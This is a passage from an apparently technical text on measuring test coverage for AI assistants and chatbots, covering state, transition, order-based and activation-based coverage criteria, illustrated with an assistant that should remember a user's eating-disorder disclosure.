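People can read and argue about a hand-written list of state variables, but the list captures only what the tester thought of. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, defines a state more generally as the agent's location in its workflow, the current values of its variables, and a hash of the conversation history up to a fixed window. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing one character normally changes the code.

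The hash alone would create far too many states, since two wordings of the same disclosure would produce different hashes. Bhardwaj therefore maps the raw states onto a smaller set of abstract ones, but the definition does not say how to group them, so the tester still has to decide. The fixed window can also cause problems, because a disclosure that falls outside it no longer affects the hash and stays in the state only if one of the variables records it.

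Because there is no fixed limit on the number of states an agent might reach, Bhardwaj does not divide by a total. The score is instead

*C* = 1 − e^(−*n*/λ)

where *n* is the number of distinct abstract states that the tests reached. The constant λ is the number of states expected for that kind of agent, which the tester estimates from experience. Each new state raises the score by less than the one before, and the score approaches 100% without reaching it.

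With λ = 6, this formula gives a suite that reaches all six states of the six-state model a score of 63%, because 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The ordinary coverage ratio would be 100%. If the tester had estimated λ as 3, the same suite would score 86%, and with λ = 12 it would score 39%. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether states are missing or the estimate was poor.

The formula also doesn't show what remains to be tested. Two suites that each reach three states get the same score, even if only one includes a stored disclosure. For a fixed λ, the score ranks suites in the same order as *n*, so reporting *n* would be just as informative and wouldn't look like a share of a known total.

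Other measures in the same framework do have totals. Tool coverage is the number of tools an agent used divided by the number available, so a score of 0.30 with ten tools means seven went unused, and the tester can name them.

Path coverage, which counts distinct sequences of actions, lies in between because its total is an estimate. Bhardwaj borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If tests reveal *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 20 paths, 8 of them seen once and 4 seen twice, the estimate is 28 and coverage is 71%. Finding one more new path raises the estimate to about 31 and lowers coverage to 67%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can temporarily fall in this way as testing continues. The fall is still informative, because frequent new paths suggest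 that many more remain.

### States learned from a model's activations

Researchers have also tried to find states inside the neural network, so they don't have to decide in advance which parts of a history matter. The idea began with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one piece at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state vector, from each step to the next. *Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a speech recognition system whose state vector had 2,048 numbers.

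They ran a fifth of the training data through the network and recorded the vectors. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each vector to three numbers. They cut the range of each number into equal intervals, which divided the space into boxes, and treated each box as an abstract state. Basic state coverage is the share of boxes visited during training that the tests also visit. Other criteria measure coverage of boxes just outside the training region and of transitions between boxes.

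The number of intervals controls how fine the states are, and the results show how strongly this choice affects the coverage figure:

| Intervals per direction | States | Coverage by the starting tests | Coverage after 12 hours of automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

The 5.5% coverage in the last row represents more than 14,000 states, compared with about 144 in the first row. The finest grid has about a hundred times as many covered states as the coarsest, but its coverage percentage is about a fifth as high.

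Du and colleagues also made small changes to recordings, meant to leave the words clear to a listener, and compared the states visited in each pair of original and altered recordings. More than 5% of pairs shared at least 90% of their states with the coarsest grid, while more than 85% shared at most 10% with the finest. The finer grid is better at detecting small differences inside the network, but recordings of the same words then count as almost unrelated tests.

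A grid of equal boxes can also split groups of similar vectors. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) instead used clustering, which forms the groups from the data. It introduced quality measures for choosing the number of groups, including purity and richness. Purity compares the output labels of the network states in the same group, and broadly helps avoid groups that are too coarse. Richness depends on how many network states each group contains, and broadly helps avoid groups that are too fine. The tests used handwritten digits and eight spoken commands, both far simpler than open conversation.

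Large language models generally don't carry a single state vector from message to message as recurrent networks do, but researchers can record the activity of their internal layers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start from 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, and record activations in the middle layers of a model. Principal component analysis finds the 64 directions in which these activations vary most. For a new prompt *x*, the score on direction *j* is

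*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼᵀ(*a*(*x*) − μ₀)

where *a*(*x*) is the activation vector, μ₀ is the average over the calibration set and *v*ⱼ is the direction. The score measures how far the prompt lies along that direction from the average.

Six criteria then measure coverage, each as a share of a finite total. One is the share of the 64 directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. Another is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that exceed a threshold together. A third groups the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and measures the share that are the closest cluster to at least one test prompt.

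Measuring coverage only along these directions removes much of the noise. When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts, which did not test safety, to a suite of harmful ones, the average of their six criteria rose by 0.76%, while the average of five older criteria based on individual neurons rose by 21.56%.

However, the percentages are hard to compare between models. With the same thresholds, one plain suite covered 99% of the directions in Qwen but only 49% in Llama. A suite at 99% has almost no room to improve, so that figure can't guide further testing. Wei and colleagues also offer a version that sets the thresholds from the calibration data.

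The method has larger gaps for conversations with memory. Its experiments score single prompts rather than conversations, and the main ones use three small open models. A tester could record activations at the end of every turn, with the history and memories included, but the published results do not show whether the resulting states would distinguish a remembered disclosure from a forgotten one. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial assistants rarely have. Its list of safety concepts comes from the calibration prompts, so a danger missing from those prompts may have no separate direction.

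Testers can also use an unvisited state in the hand-written model to decide which test to write next. If stored–sensitive is missing, the tester writes a conversation with a disclosure, a new session and a message of distress. With a missing cluster, such as cluster 17, someone first has to work out what it represents. Whether coverage of activations predicts failures is a separate empirical question.

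### Intended and observed coverage

A script specifies the states a test is supposed to reach, but the conversation may reach different ones. Intended coverage counts the states in the script, and observed coverage counts the states in the recorded run.

The scripts for two conversations, M, D, T, A and D, N, A, M, A, together pass through all six states, so the suite's intended coverage is 100%. If the system fails to save the disclosure when the first session of the second conversation ends, the later requests arrive in none–ordinary and none–sensitive. The run then never reaches either stored state, and observed coverage is four out of six. A strict plan in that second session still counts as a failure, but it does not show how the assistant treats a stored disclosure.

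The person or program playing the user can also depart from the script. A simulated user in the first conversation might skip the email task, which removes session–ordinary from the run. The simulated user might also add "given my history with food" to the request for a diet plan. This mistake is easier to miss because the sequence of events still looks right, even though the user has reminded the assistant of the fact it was supposed to remember.

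Chen and colleagues compared three ways of controlling a simulated user on 40 scenarios. In the first, a language model received the whole scenario and chose what to reveal and when. It often ended the task early or let side issues replace the final request. In the second, the model had fixed instructions for each turn, but it could still leave out a key fact, give away the answer or contradict itself. In the third, a model interpreted the assistant's last reply, fixed rules chose the user's next action, and a model put that action into words. In a manual check, this design followed the scenarios much more reliably than the other two.

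When Chen and colleagues replaced their simulated user with fixed templates that delivered the same information, the pass rate on 200 matched cases rose from 36.5% to 43.5%. The templates kept to the plan but seem to have made the test easier by stating everything plainly.

Replaying user messages from an earlier conversation with a different model causes another kind of mismatch. Chen and colleagues paired models that had passed a scenario with models that had failed it, and gave one model in each pair the user messages recorded with the other. The receiving model's result changed to match the source model's in 45.8% of cases when the source had passed and 54.2% when it had failed. Replaying a model's own recorded messages changed the result in only 3.6% of cases. Recorded messages respond to replies that the new model never gave, so the conversation may no longer make sense even if it contains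 all the intended events. In the diet-plan example, a scripted P has no caution to push back on if the assistant gives the plan without one.

*TurnFlow* compares only the user's side. To observe when an assistant fails to save something, the tester has to read the memory store after every session and label its contents. If a product doesn't show its memories, the tester can start another session and ask what the assistant remembers, preferably on a duplicate account, since the question becomes part of the history. The answer is weak evidence, because an assistant may have a memory it doesn't mention.

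Tan and colleagues show how much the two kinds of coverage can differ. In their study, an instruction in a skill document counts as covered only if the record of the run shows that the instruction's condition arose. Having the document available is not enough. They label each instruction *not covered*, *pass* or *fail*. Pass and fail both count as covered, since the run tested the behaviour either way. Across five combinations of agent and model, the runs covered only 38.66% to 45.51% of the constraints on average. Even successful runs left a large share untested, because an agent can finish a task without needing most of the document.

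### Checking the labels

Observed coverage is accurate only if the labels are. Tan and colleagues checked their labelling before using a language model to label the full set of runs. Two people independently labelled a sample of 359 pairs, each consisting of one constraint and one recorded run. Comparing the two people's labels tests whether the written rules are clear, since a model can't reliably follow rules that people interpret differently. The language model then labelled the same pairs, and the researchers compared its labels with the human ones.

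| Comparison | Covered or not covered | All three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 98.05% (κ = 0.961) | 95.54% (κ = 0.924) |
| Model with human | 88.58% (κ = 0.770) | 81.89% (κ = 0.695) |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). The correction is especially important for rare events. If one message in 50 contains a disclosure, a labeller that never marks a disclosure is right 98% of the time, but its κ is 0.

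Tan and colleagues consider the model's agreement with the human labels high enough to measure coverage at scale. It is less reliable for comparing agents, because the model and the human labels disagreed on 41 of the 359 pairs (11.4%), while the highest and lowest coverage among the five combinations differed by only 6.85 percentage points. Errors that affected all five equally wouldn't change their order, but the sample came from runs of just one combination, so the check can't show whether the errors were similar for the others.

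Labels for conversations need a stricter check because errors carry forward. If a labeller misses a disclosure in the second message, every later state in that session may be wrong. If labelling is 95% accurate on each message and errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-message conversations would have every event labelled correctly (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Testers should compare the resulting states as well as the labels on individual messages. They should also draw enough examples from each state, since a random sample might contain hardly any from the stored–sensitive state.

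If the labeller wrongly marks a state as not covered, the tester runs an unnecessary test, but if it wrongly marks a state as covered, the gap drops off the list and nobody goes back to test it. When a failure in a state could seriously harm someone, a person should therefore read at least one of the transcripts labelled as reaching that state.

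## Coverage of states and transitions

The conversation M, D, T, N, M, A passes through all six states of the diet-plan model but asks for a diet plan in only one of them. Stronger criteria also count which events occur in each state and which transitions follow one another. Engineers developed these criteria for systems such as telephone exchanges and cruise controls, which already had state diagrams. An assistant has no such diagram, which changes what the criteria can guarantee and what their coverage ratios mean.

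### From single states to runs of transitions

The weakest criterion, all-states coverage, requires the tests to visit every feasible state. All-transitions coverage requires them to take every feasible transition, so they must try each possible event in each state. Offutt and Abdurazik (1999), in *Generating Tests from UML Specifications*, define a stronger criterion, transition-pair coverage, which requires some test to take two transitions in sequence wherever the first ends in the state where the second begins.

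Chow (1978) gives a general form of transition coverage in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*. An *n*-switch is a run of *n* + 1 consecutive transitions, so a 0-switch is a single transition and a 1-switch is a pair. A suite achieves *n*-switch coverage if it includes every feasible *n*-switch.

Each criterion implies the weaker ones if every transition can be followed by another. A suite that contains every pair also contains every transition, and a suite that takes every transition visits every state. The reverse doesn't hold, as the conversation at the start of this section shows.

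The diet-plan model has 36 transitions, because each of its six states accepts six events. The table gives the state that follows each event, and an entry of "stays" also counts as a transition.

| State | D | M | T | A or P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None–ordinary | session–sensitive | none–sensitive | stays | stays | stays |
| None–sensitive | session–sensitive | stays | none–ordinary | stays | none–ordinary |
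| Session–sensitive | stays | stays | session–ordinary | stays | stored–ordinary |
| Session–ordinary | session–sensitive | session–sensitive | stays | stays | stored–ordinary |
| Stored–ordinary | stored–sensitive | stored–sensitive | stays | stays | stays |
| Stored–sensitive | stays | stays | stored–ordinary | stays | stored–ordinary |

The two session rows assume that the system saves the disclosure when the session ends.

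*Generating Test Data From Requirements/Specifications* (Offutt, 1998) counts pairs by matching every transition into a state with every transition out of it. Its model of a car's cruise control has four states and nine transitions. The "off" state has three transitions in and one out, so it contributes three pairs, and the four states together have 18. In the diet-plan model, the number of sequences grows faster because users can send almost any message at any time. Six events can follow each of the 36 transitions, which makes 216 pairs, and six more can follow each pair, which makes 1,296 triples. In general, there are at most 6 × 6ⁿ⁺¹ *n*-switches.

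### Covering many transitions in one conversation

To reach most states, a tester must first send other inputs, which Offutt, Liu and colleagues (2003) call a test prefix in *Generating test data from state-based specifications*. To test pushback in stored–sensitive, for example, a tester must send the prefix D, N, M, A before P. A longer conversation saves effort because each event is both a test and part of the prefix for the next one.

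The ten-event sequence A, P, M, D, T, A, N, A, M, A visits all six states and takes ten different transitions. The user asks for a diet plan, pushes back on the usual cautions, expresses distress and discloses the eating disorder. After an ordinary task, the user asks again. The user then starts a new session, asks again, expresses distress again and asks once more.

| Criterion | Requirements, at most | Covered by this conversation |
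|---|---|---|
| All states | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| All transitions | 36 | 10 (28%) |
| Transition pairs | 216 | 9 (4%) |
| Runs of three transitions | 1,296 | 8 (0.6%) |

No single conversation, however long, can cover all 36 transitions in this model. D leads out of both none–ordinary and none–sensitive, and once the system has saved the disclosure there is no way back to either state. The tester therefore needs at least two fresh accounts, or has to erase the stored memory. Two accounts and 40 events are enough:

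| Part of the suite | Events |
|---|---|
| Account 1, up to the disclosure | A, P, T, N, M, A, P, M, T, M, N, M, D |
| Account 1, rest of that session | A, P, D, M, T, A, P, T, D, T, M, T, N |
| Account 1, with the disclosure stored | A, P, T, N, D, A, P, D, M, T, M, N |
| Account 2 | D, N |

Such a suite is efficient, but its results are hard to interpret. If the assistant gives a strict plan at the nineteenth event, any of the previous eighteen might have contributed, and the tester needs shorter conversations to find out which did.

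### Failures that pairs catch and single transitions miss

Chow distinguishes operation errors, in which a state machine gives the wrong output, from transfer errors, in which it moves to the wrong state. Taking every transition once reveals every operation error in a deterministic machine, but it can miss transfer errors because a transition to the wrong state may still give the correct output.

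An assistant that gives a strict diet plan right after the disclosure makes an operation error. If it fails to save the disclosure, it makes a transfer error, because N then leads to none–ordinary instead of stored–ordinary. Suppose that a system saves the disclosure if the user moves on to another task before leaving, but loses it if the session ends while the topic is still sensitive. The 40-event suite takes this faulty transition in Account 2, then stops. The tester sees only an empty new session, which looks correct. Coverage is 36 out of 36, and the fault goes unnoticed unless the tester reads the memory store. Transition-pair coverage requires the suite to follow that N with each possible event, including A. The assistant responds to A with a strict plan, which reveals the loss.

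Transition pairs can also catch an assistant that refuses the first request but gives in when the user pushes back and asks again. The 40-event suite includes A and P in every state, but A never comes directly after P. Because P doesn't change the abstract state, all-transitions coverage counts a request before the pushback and a request after it as the same requirement, while transition-pair coverage counts them separately.

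Covering longer sequences of consecutive events catches more failures. For example, tests need to cover the triple P, P, A to catch an assistant that gives in only after two pushbacks in a row. Even triples may miss the failure if unrelated messages separate the relevant events. In that case, criteria based on order work better than criteria based on adjacency.

Chow also gives an example of a transfer error that full pair coverage misses. A suite may reach the same transition by several routes but try the event that would expose the fault only after a route on which the fault doesn't show. His remedy, the *n*-switch set cover, requires the suite to test every continuation of a transition after the same route. For the transition above, a tester would run D, N in several fresh accounts and continue with A in one, M in another, and so on. This cover detects all operation and transfer errors,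 and any superfluous states, if the machine has no unnecessary states and any two of its states produce different outputs for some sequence of *n* events.

A tester with a single safety rule can get much of this benefit with fewer tests. The diet-plan rule concerns only replies to A, so the most informative pairs are the 36 that end in A, one for each transition. These pairs would reveal both the lost disclosure and the assistant that gives in to pushback, but they would miss a harmful reply to another event, such as a cruel answer to a message of distress, which would need its own rule.

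Limited evidence from ordinary software suggests that transition pairs are not always the best use of extra tests. Offutt and Abdurazik put 25 faults into a cruise-control program of about 400 lines, four of them mistakes made during its original development. A suite of 27 tests that ran every statement found 16 faults, and 34 transition-pair tests found 18. Another 34 tests found all 25 by following full predicate coverage, which varies each condition for a transition separately and includes cases where the transition should not happen. For example, a user who mentions a friend's eating disorder should leave the disclosure status at none. One program and one set of tests per criterion are too few to show how general the ranking is, but tests for transitions that should not happen take little work to add.

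### What Chow's method guarantees

Chow's main method goes further than any of these criteria. If its assumptions hold, a system that passes its finite set of tests has no sequencing errors. He developed the method to compare a design on paper with a written specification, but the theorem behind it applies to any two machines that meet the assumptions, so testers can also use it to compare a model with a running system.

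The method needs an estimate of *m*, the largest number of states the other machine might have. Let *k* be the number of states in the model and *X* the set of possible events. The tester then builds two sets of event sequences:

- *P* contains, for every transition, a sequence that reaches its starting state and the same sequence with the transition's event added.
- *W* contains sequences that tell the model's states apart, because any two states give different outputs to at least one of them.

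The tests are all the sequences in *P* followed by all those in

*Z* = *W* ∪ *X*·*W* ∪ … ∪ *X*ᵐ⁻ᵏ·*W*

where the dot means "followed by" and *X*ᵐ⁻ᵏ stands for every sequence of *m* − *k* events. *P* takes each transition, and *W* then checks where it led. The additional events search for states that the model lacks. If the two machines give the same outputs on all these tests, they give the same outputs on every possible sequence, however long.

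Chow applied the method by hand to three designs. A module from a process-control system, with five states and four inputs, needed 48 tests averaging three inputs each. They revealed a subtle error that a suite covering every transition, or even every pair of transitions, could have missed. For a graphics command language, about 400 tests revealed eight errors, but covering every transition would have revealed those too. For a telephone system, he checked only a few of the 135 tests and found no errors.

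### Why the guarantee does not carry over to a language model

Chow's method assumes that the current state and the input fully determine the output and the next state. A single pass is conclusive under that assumption, but it is only one sample for a language model, whose replies are random.

Randomness also affects the prefixes. Chow's tests repeat a prefix and follow it with different sequences, relying on the prefix to reach the same state each time. When a tester repeats D, A, P with an assistant, the replies differ, and so does the state, because the replies become part of the history. A tester with programming access can avoid this by saving the transcript and memory store and continuing each test from an exact copy, although the next reply will still be random.

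Chow's method doesn't require the states to be visible, because the sequences in *W* identify them through their outputs. For the diet-plan model, *W* could contain just A, as long as the assistant gives restrictive plans to users who have disclosed nothing. An assistant that refuses such plans to everyone may be safe, but it would answer A the same way in all six states, so its replies wouldn't show whether it remembered the disclosure.

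More fundamentally, the six states are the tester's labels, and two histories with the same label may lead to different behaviour. Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing*, acknowledge the same weakness in ordinary software. Testers group tests they expect to pass or fail together, but the grouping may be wrong, and testers may not control all of the system's inputs. Elyasaf and colleagues therefore assign each group a probability of revealing a fault and update it as results arrive. This approach suits an assistant better than a proof of correctness does.

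Chow also requires a minimal model, meaning that no two states always produce identical responses. The six-state model is not minimal, because the correct answer to A depends only on whether the user has disclosed the disorder. A minimal version has just two states, undisclosed and disclosed. Minimising the model removes the topic and the location of the disclosure, which the tester included because a faulty assistant might respond to them.

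In principle, a larger *m* restores what minimisation removes, because the extra events test for states beyond those in the model. But with *k* = 2, the method needs 13 test sequences if the assistant has at most two states and 17,107 if it has at most six, before the tester removes impossible ones. Each further state multiplies the total by about six. An assistant's behaviour can depend on any detail of its history and memories, so nobody can justify a limit on the number of states that is small enough to be useful.

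Two other assumptions are easier to assess. The first is a fixed starting state, and a new account with no history or memories is a reasonable one, at least until the company updates the AI model. The second is that the state model specifies a response to every input in every state. This fails for pushback in a user's first message, because there is no earlier reply to dispute. Without Chow's guarantee, testers can still use the criteria as lists of what to try.

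### Transitions that a tester cannot force

A tester can send any message but cannot choose the assistant's reply or what the system saves. Some test requirements are infeasible because no conversation could meet them. Others are unforceable, meaning they can be met only if the assistant or its memory system behaves in a particular way.

If pushback (P) has to refer to a caution from the current session, it can never come directly after N, so six of the 216 pairs are infeasible. In other positions, P is possible only if the assistant has given a caution. Likewise, D followed by N leads to a stored state only if the system writes the memory. If the system does so only some of the time, N has two possible outcomes from each session state, and the model has 38 transitions instead of 36. The tester can trigger N but can't choose which outcome follows.

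The denominator of the coverage ratio excludes infeasible requirements, and Elyasaf and colleagues also count only requirements that some possible test could meet. When the system under test is an assistant, it is hard to decide what counts as possible. The table is based on the assumption that only replies to A contain cautions.

| What the tester counts as possible | States | Transitions | Pairs | Triples |
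|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any event in any state | 6 | 36 | 216 | 1,296 |
| Pushback only after a caution in the same session | 6 | 36 | 210 | 1,206 |
| The same, but the system never saves the disclosure | 4 | 24 | 140 | 804 |
| The disclosure is saved, but the assistant never gives a caution | 6 | 30 | 150 | 750 |

A suite that covers 24 transitions scores 67% against the second row and could score 100% against the third. The third row's smaller denominator is right if the product has no memory feature or the user has turned it off. But if the system is supposed to save the disclosure and doesn't, the suite could score 100% even though the system has failed.

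The last row is worse. An assistant that gives strict plans without any caution makes pushback impossible in every state. A tester who removes P from the list then has fewer requirements to meet, so the more careless assistant is easier to cover in full. Testers should therefore exclude only requirements that no acceptable assistant could meet. They should keep the rest in the denominator and separately count those the suite attempted without success. Reporting "30 of 36 transitions taken, six attempted but not taken" is far more informative than reporting 100%.

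With enough access, a tester can force these transitions by writing them into the input. For example, a tester could insert a caution that the assistant never gave, or put the disclosure directly into the memory store. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they gave models invented histories of refusals and acceptances. Such tests show how the model responds to a caution or a stored disclosure, but not whether the real system would have given the caution or stored the disclosure, so their coverage should be reported in a separate column.

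### Chatbots with designed flows

These criteria are much easier to apply to task-based chatbots, which book rooms or convert currencies, for example, because a developer specifies the conversation in advance on a platform such as Rasa or Google's Dialogflow. The design lists the intents (the goals that a user's message can express), the entities (types of data such as a currency, each with a set of accepted values) and the flows that connect them. Some intents may also require a context, which is a temporary memory of earlier messages.

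Even here, coverage is a recent idea. *Mutation Testing for Task Oriented Chatbots* (2024) describes a lack of methods for measuring how complete a chatbot's tests are. *Coverage-based Strategies for the Automated Synthesis of Test Scenarios for Conversational Agents* (2024) proposes coverage criteria for such designs and methods for generating tests that meet them. Some of these methods also reduce the number of tests. In experiments on open-source Dialogflow and Rasa agents, including a comparison with an existing tool, the approach produced more correct tests, increased coverage and reduced testing time.

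In *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*, Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025) give detailed figures for their test generator, CTG. It starts from tests produced by Botium, a widely used testing tool, then holds real conversations with the chatbot and branches whenever the chatbot's design allows another wording or value. They compared CTG with Botium and with Charm, another extension of Botium, on seven chatbots with 3 to 11 intents each. They also made small deliberate changes to the chatbots, called mutants, and counted how many each test suite detected.

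| Measure | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Tests that were correct | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Entity values covered | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| Mutants detected, out of 97 | 46 | 44 | 55 |

Intent coverage is a weak criterion because it requires each intent to occur only once, in any order. CTG still missed about a quarter of the intents with the complete design available. Rapisarda and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to two kinds of intent. Fallback intents handle messages that the chatbot doesn't understand, and the generators rarely produce such messages because they work from examples of correct use. Other intents become available only after certain earlier messages, so a test must send those messages first. One Botium test for the currency converter opened with "now into Euros" and got an error, while the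 CTG test began with a request to convert 30 dollars.

The results also show that coverage can be only loosely related to fault detection. On the shopping chatbot, CTG used 196 tests to cover 91% of the intents and detected 10 of 22 mutants, while Charm used 20 tests to cover 36% of the intents and detected 11.

The tools were also weak at checking replies. They compared each reply with an expected text, so a test could fail because the chatbot opened with "Good day" instead of "Hi". CTG takes its expected text from the chatbot's own recorded replies. This helps detect later changes, but if the original reply was unsafe, the test would treat it as correct. *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025) still lists limited coverage of conversations and limited detection of bugs as weaknesses of all three tools. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) describes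 simple scenarios and weak checks of replies as continuing problems in the field.

### Assistants without a designed flow

The design of a task-based chatbot gives testers a denominator for coverage, such as the number of intents. Two testers who open the same Dialogflow project will count the same intents, but two testers of a general assistant could reasonably choose six states or 60. The design also helps testers judge whether a transition is correct. If a booking chatbot skips the question about dates, it has departed from its flow, but if a general assistant departs from a tester's six-state model, the model may be wrong.

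Testers of designed chatbots can also see more of what happened during a test. Rapisarda and colleagues used the chatbots' logs to find out which intents each test triggered. An assistant's transcript has no such record, so someone has to label the states afterwards, which introduces errors.

One partial substitute is to derive a flow from recorded conversations. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn customer-service dialogues into a flowchart, then measures how well the chart fits. One measure is the share of messages in a dialogue that match some node of the chart. A stricter one is the share of dialogues that run from a start node to an end node with no unmatched messages. A ten-message dialogue with one unmatched message scores 90% on the first measure and fails the second.

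These measures show how much of the recorded dialogue the chart accounts for, whereas test coverage shows how much of the chart a suite has exercised. A tester could still use them to check whether a hand-written model leaves out much of what users do. A derived chart is a limited source of test requirements because it contains only what past users did, and rare but dangerous sequences may be missing. It also records what the service did, including any mistakes. Customer service is a narrow field in which most conversations follow a procedure, whereas general assistants have no comparable limit.

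A tester can also list the capabilities first and use the list to direct the tests. *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* reports that tools which generate all their scenarios from an agent's documents in one pass concentrate on the most prominent topic and leave most capabilities untested. Its method represents the capabilities as a graph, tracks which intents the scenarios have covered and aims each new round at the gaps. A tester could do the same with the 36 transitions of the diet-plan model, generating conversations for those that no recorded run has taken. This couldn't find a state that the tester had left out of the model.

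## Coverage of the order in which events occur

A user might disclose an eating disorder, spend twenty messages on emails and recipes, and then ask for a strict diet plan. Covering runs of consecutive transitions misses the link between the disclosure and the request, and a state model captures it only if the tester chose disclosure as a variable. To use a criterion based on order, the tester only has to list the events.

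A test suite has *t*-way order coverage if, for every choice of *t* distinct events, each possible ordering of them occurs in some test, possibly with other events in between. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) developed this criterion in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* to test event-driven software.

With *n* events, there are *n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *t* + 1) ordered sequences of *t* different events to cover. The six events of the diet-plan example give 30 ordered pairs, 120 triples and 360 quadruples. The conversation D, T, N, M, A covers the triple D, N, A, even though an email task (T) comes between the disclosure (D) and the new session (N), and a message of distress (M) comes between the new session and the request (A).

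### Order and adjacency

The same three events test different parts of an assistant depending on their order:

| Order | What the reply to A tests |
|---|---|
| D, N, A | Whether the assistant uses a disclosure from its memory store |
| N, D, A | Whether it uses a disclosure from the current session |
| D, A, N | The same, in the account's first session |
| A, D, N or A, N, D or N, A, D | How it answers a user who has disclosed nothing |

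Covering ordered pairs of events is not enough to test the memory store. The conversations N, D, A and A, D, N together contain all six ordered pairs of a new session (N), a disclosure (D) and a request (A), but in neither does a new session fall between the disclosure and the request. Only coverage of ordered triples guarantees that the tests include the sequence D, N, A.

Order coverage allows a gap between events but does not require one. A request immediately after the disclosure covers the pair D, A, as does a request twenty messages later. A tester who wants to test for forgetting has to add a separate requirement for a long gap.

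Some faults depend instead on events happening one right after another. Elyasaf and colleagues compared suites of ten tests on software with known bugs, choosing the suites to cover either as many event orders or as many runs of consecutive events as possible. One bug, in a communication protocol, appeared when the sender received two acknowledgements in a row. The suites chosen for consecutive events caught it 70.9% of the time, while those chosen for order caught it 19.8% of the time, slightly less than random suites (21.9%). Another bug, in the online learning platform Moodle, involved a teacher adding a question, a student submitting the exam and the teacher then submitting the question. The suites chosen for order caught this bug 98.6% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those chosen for consecutive events.

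Neither criterion can replace the other, and Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*, describe measures of both kinds.

### Six tests for every order of three events

A sequence covering array is a small set of event orderings that achieves *t*-way order coverage. In the standard version, every test contains every event exactly once. Two tests cover both orders of every pair, however many events there are, because the tester can put the events in any order for the first test and reverse that order for the second.

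Triples need more tests. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of six tests for four events, shown here with the disclosure, the ordinary task, the new session and the request in place of their letters:

| Test | Order of events | What the reply to A tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, A, T, N | A disclosure just made |
| 2 | T, D, N, A | A stored disclosure |
| 3 | T, A, N, D | No disclosure yet |
| 4 | N, D, T, A | A disclosure followed by a change of subject |
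| 5 | N, A, T, D | No disclosure yet |
| 6 | A, D, N, T | No disclosure yet |

Each test contains four ordered triples, and the six tests contain all 24 exactly once. No smaller array exists, since three events have six orderings and each test can contain only one of them. In general, an array needs at least *t*! tests. Gentle, Horsley and Wanless report in *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) that an array of this size always exists for *t* + 1 events but rarely for more. They also trace the arrays to the mathematician Joel Spencer's work in the 1970s, long before software testers had the same idea.

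Triples are also useful for testing a rule about a single event. For any two events other than A, the array includes a test with both before the request, a test with both after it, and tests with each one alone before it. For D and N, these are tests 2, 3, 1 and 5. If an assistant fails only when two particular events have both happened before the request, at least one test will include that situation.

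The array does not cover every order of four events. The sequence D, T, N, A is missing, so a memory system that saves only the last topic of each session could pass all six tests. It could pass test 2 because the disclosure is the last topic before the session ends, and test 4 because the request comes before the session ends.

### How the greedy algorithm builds larger arrays

For larger problems, Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which picks the best available test at each step without planning ahead:

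1. Generate a fixed number of random orderings of all the events.
2. Count how many uncovered *t*-way orders each one contains.
3. Keep the ordering with the highest count and mark its orders as covered.
4. Reverse that ordering and add it as the next test.
5. Repeat until no order is left uncovered.

The reversal in step 4 needs no search, and it always covers as many new orders as the test it reverses. Every earlier test entered the array along with its reverse, so if the array already contained A, N, D, it also contained D, N, A. Therefore, if D, N, A is new in the chosen test, A, N, D is new in the reversed one.

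The number of tests grows slowly because each good test removes a share of the remaining orders. A random ordering places three given events in one given sequence with probability 1/6, so the average test covers a sixth of the triples still missing, and the best test covers at least that many. If *U*₀ is the number of orders at the start, the number left after *k* tests is at most

*U*ₖ = *U*₀(1 − 1/*t*!)ᵏ

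For triples of ten events, *U*₀ is 720, and the formula falls below 1 at the 37th test. The number of uncovered orders must be a whole number, so 37 tests are always enough. The real algorithm needs only 14, but it examines a random sample of orderings, so it has no strict guarantee. Doubling the number of events multiplies the number of triples by about eight, which adds only 11 or 12 tests to the bound. With fixed *t*, the number of tests therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of events.

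The number of tests must grow at least logarithmically with the number of events, however the array is built. For any event A, each test places every other event either before or after A, so *N* tests can produce at most 2ᴺ different before-and-after records. If two events had the same record, no test would place A between them, and the array would miss the orders with A in the middle. The *n* − 1 events other than A therefore need different records, which requires at least log₂(*n* − 1) tests. *Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) gives tighter limits that also grow logarithmically.

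The greedy arrays are small, but later work found smaller ones:

| Events | Length of order | Orders to cover | Greedy algorithm | Smaller array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 120 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 720 | 14 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 6,840 | 22 | 12 |
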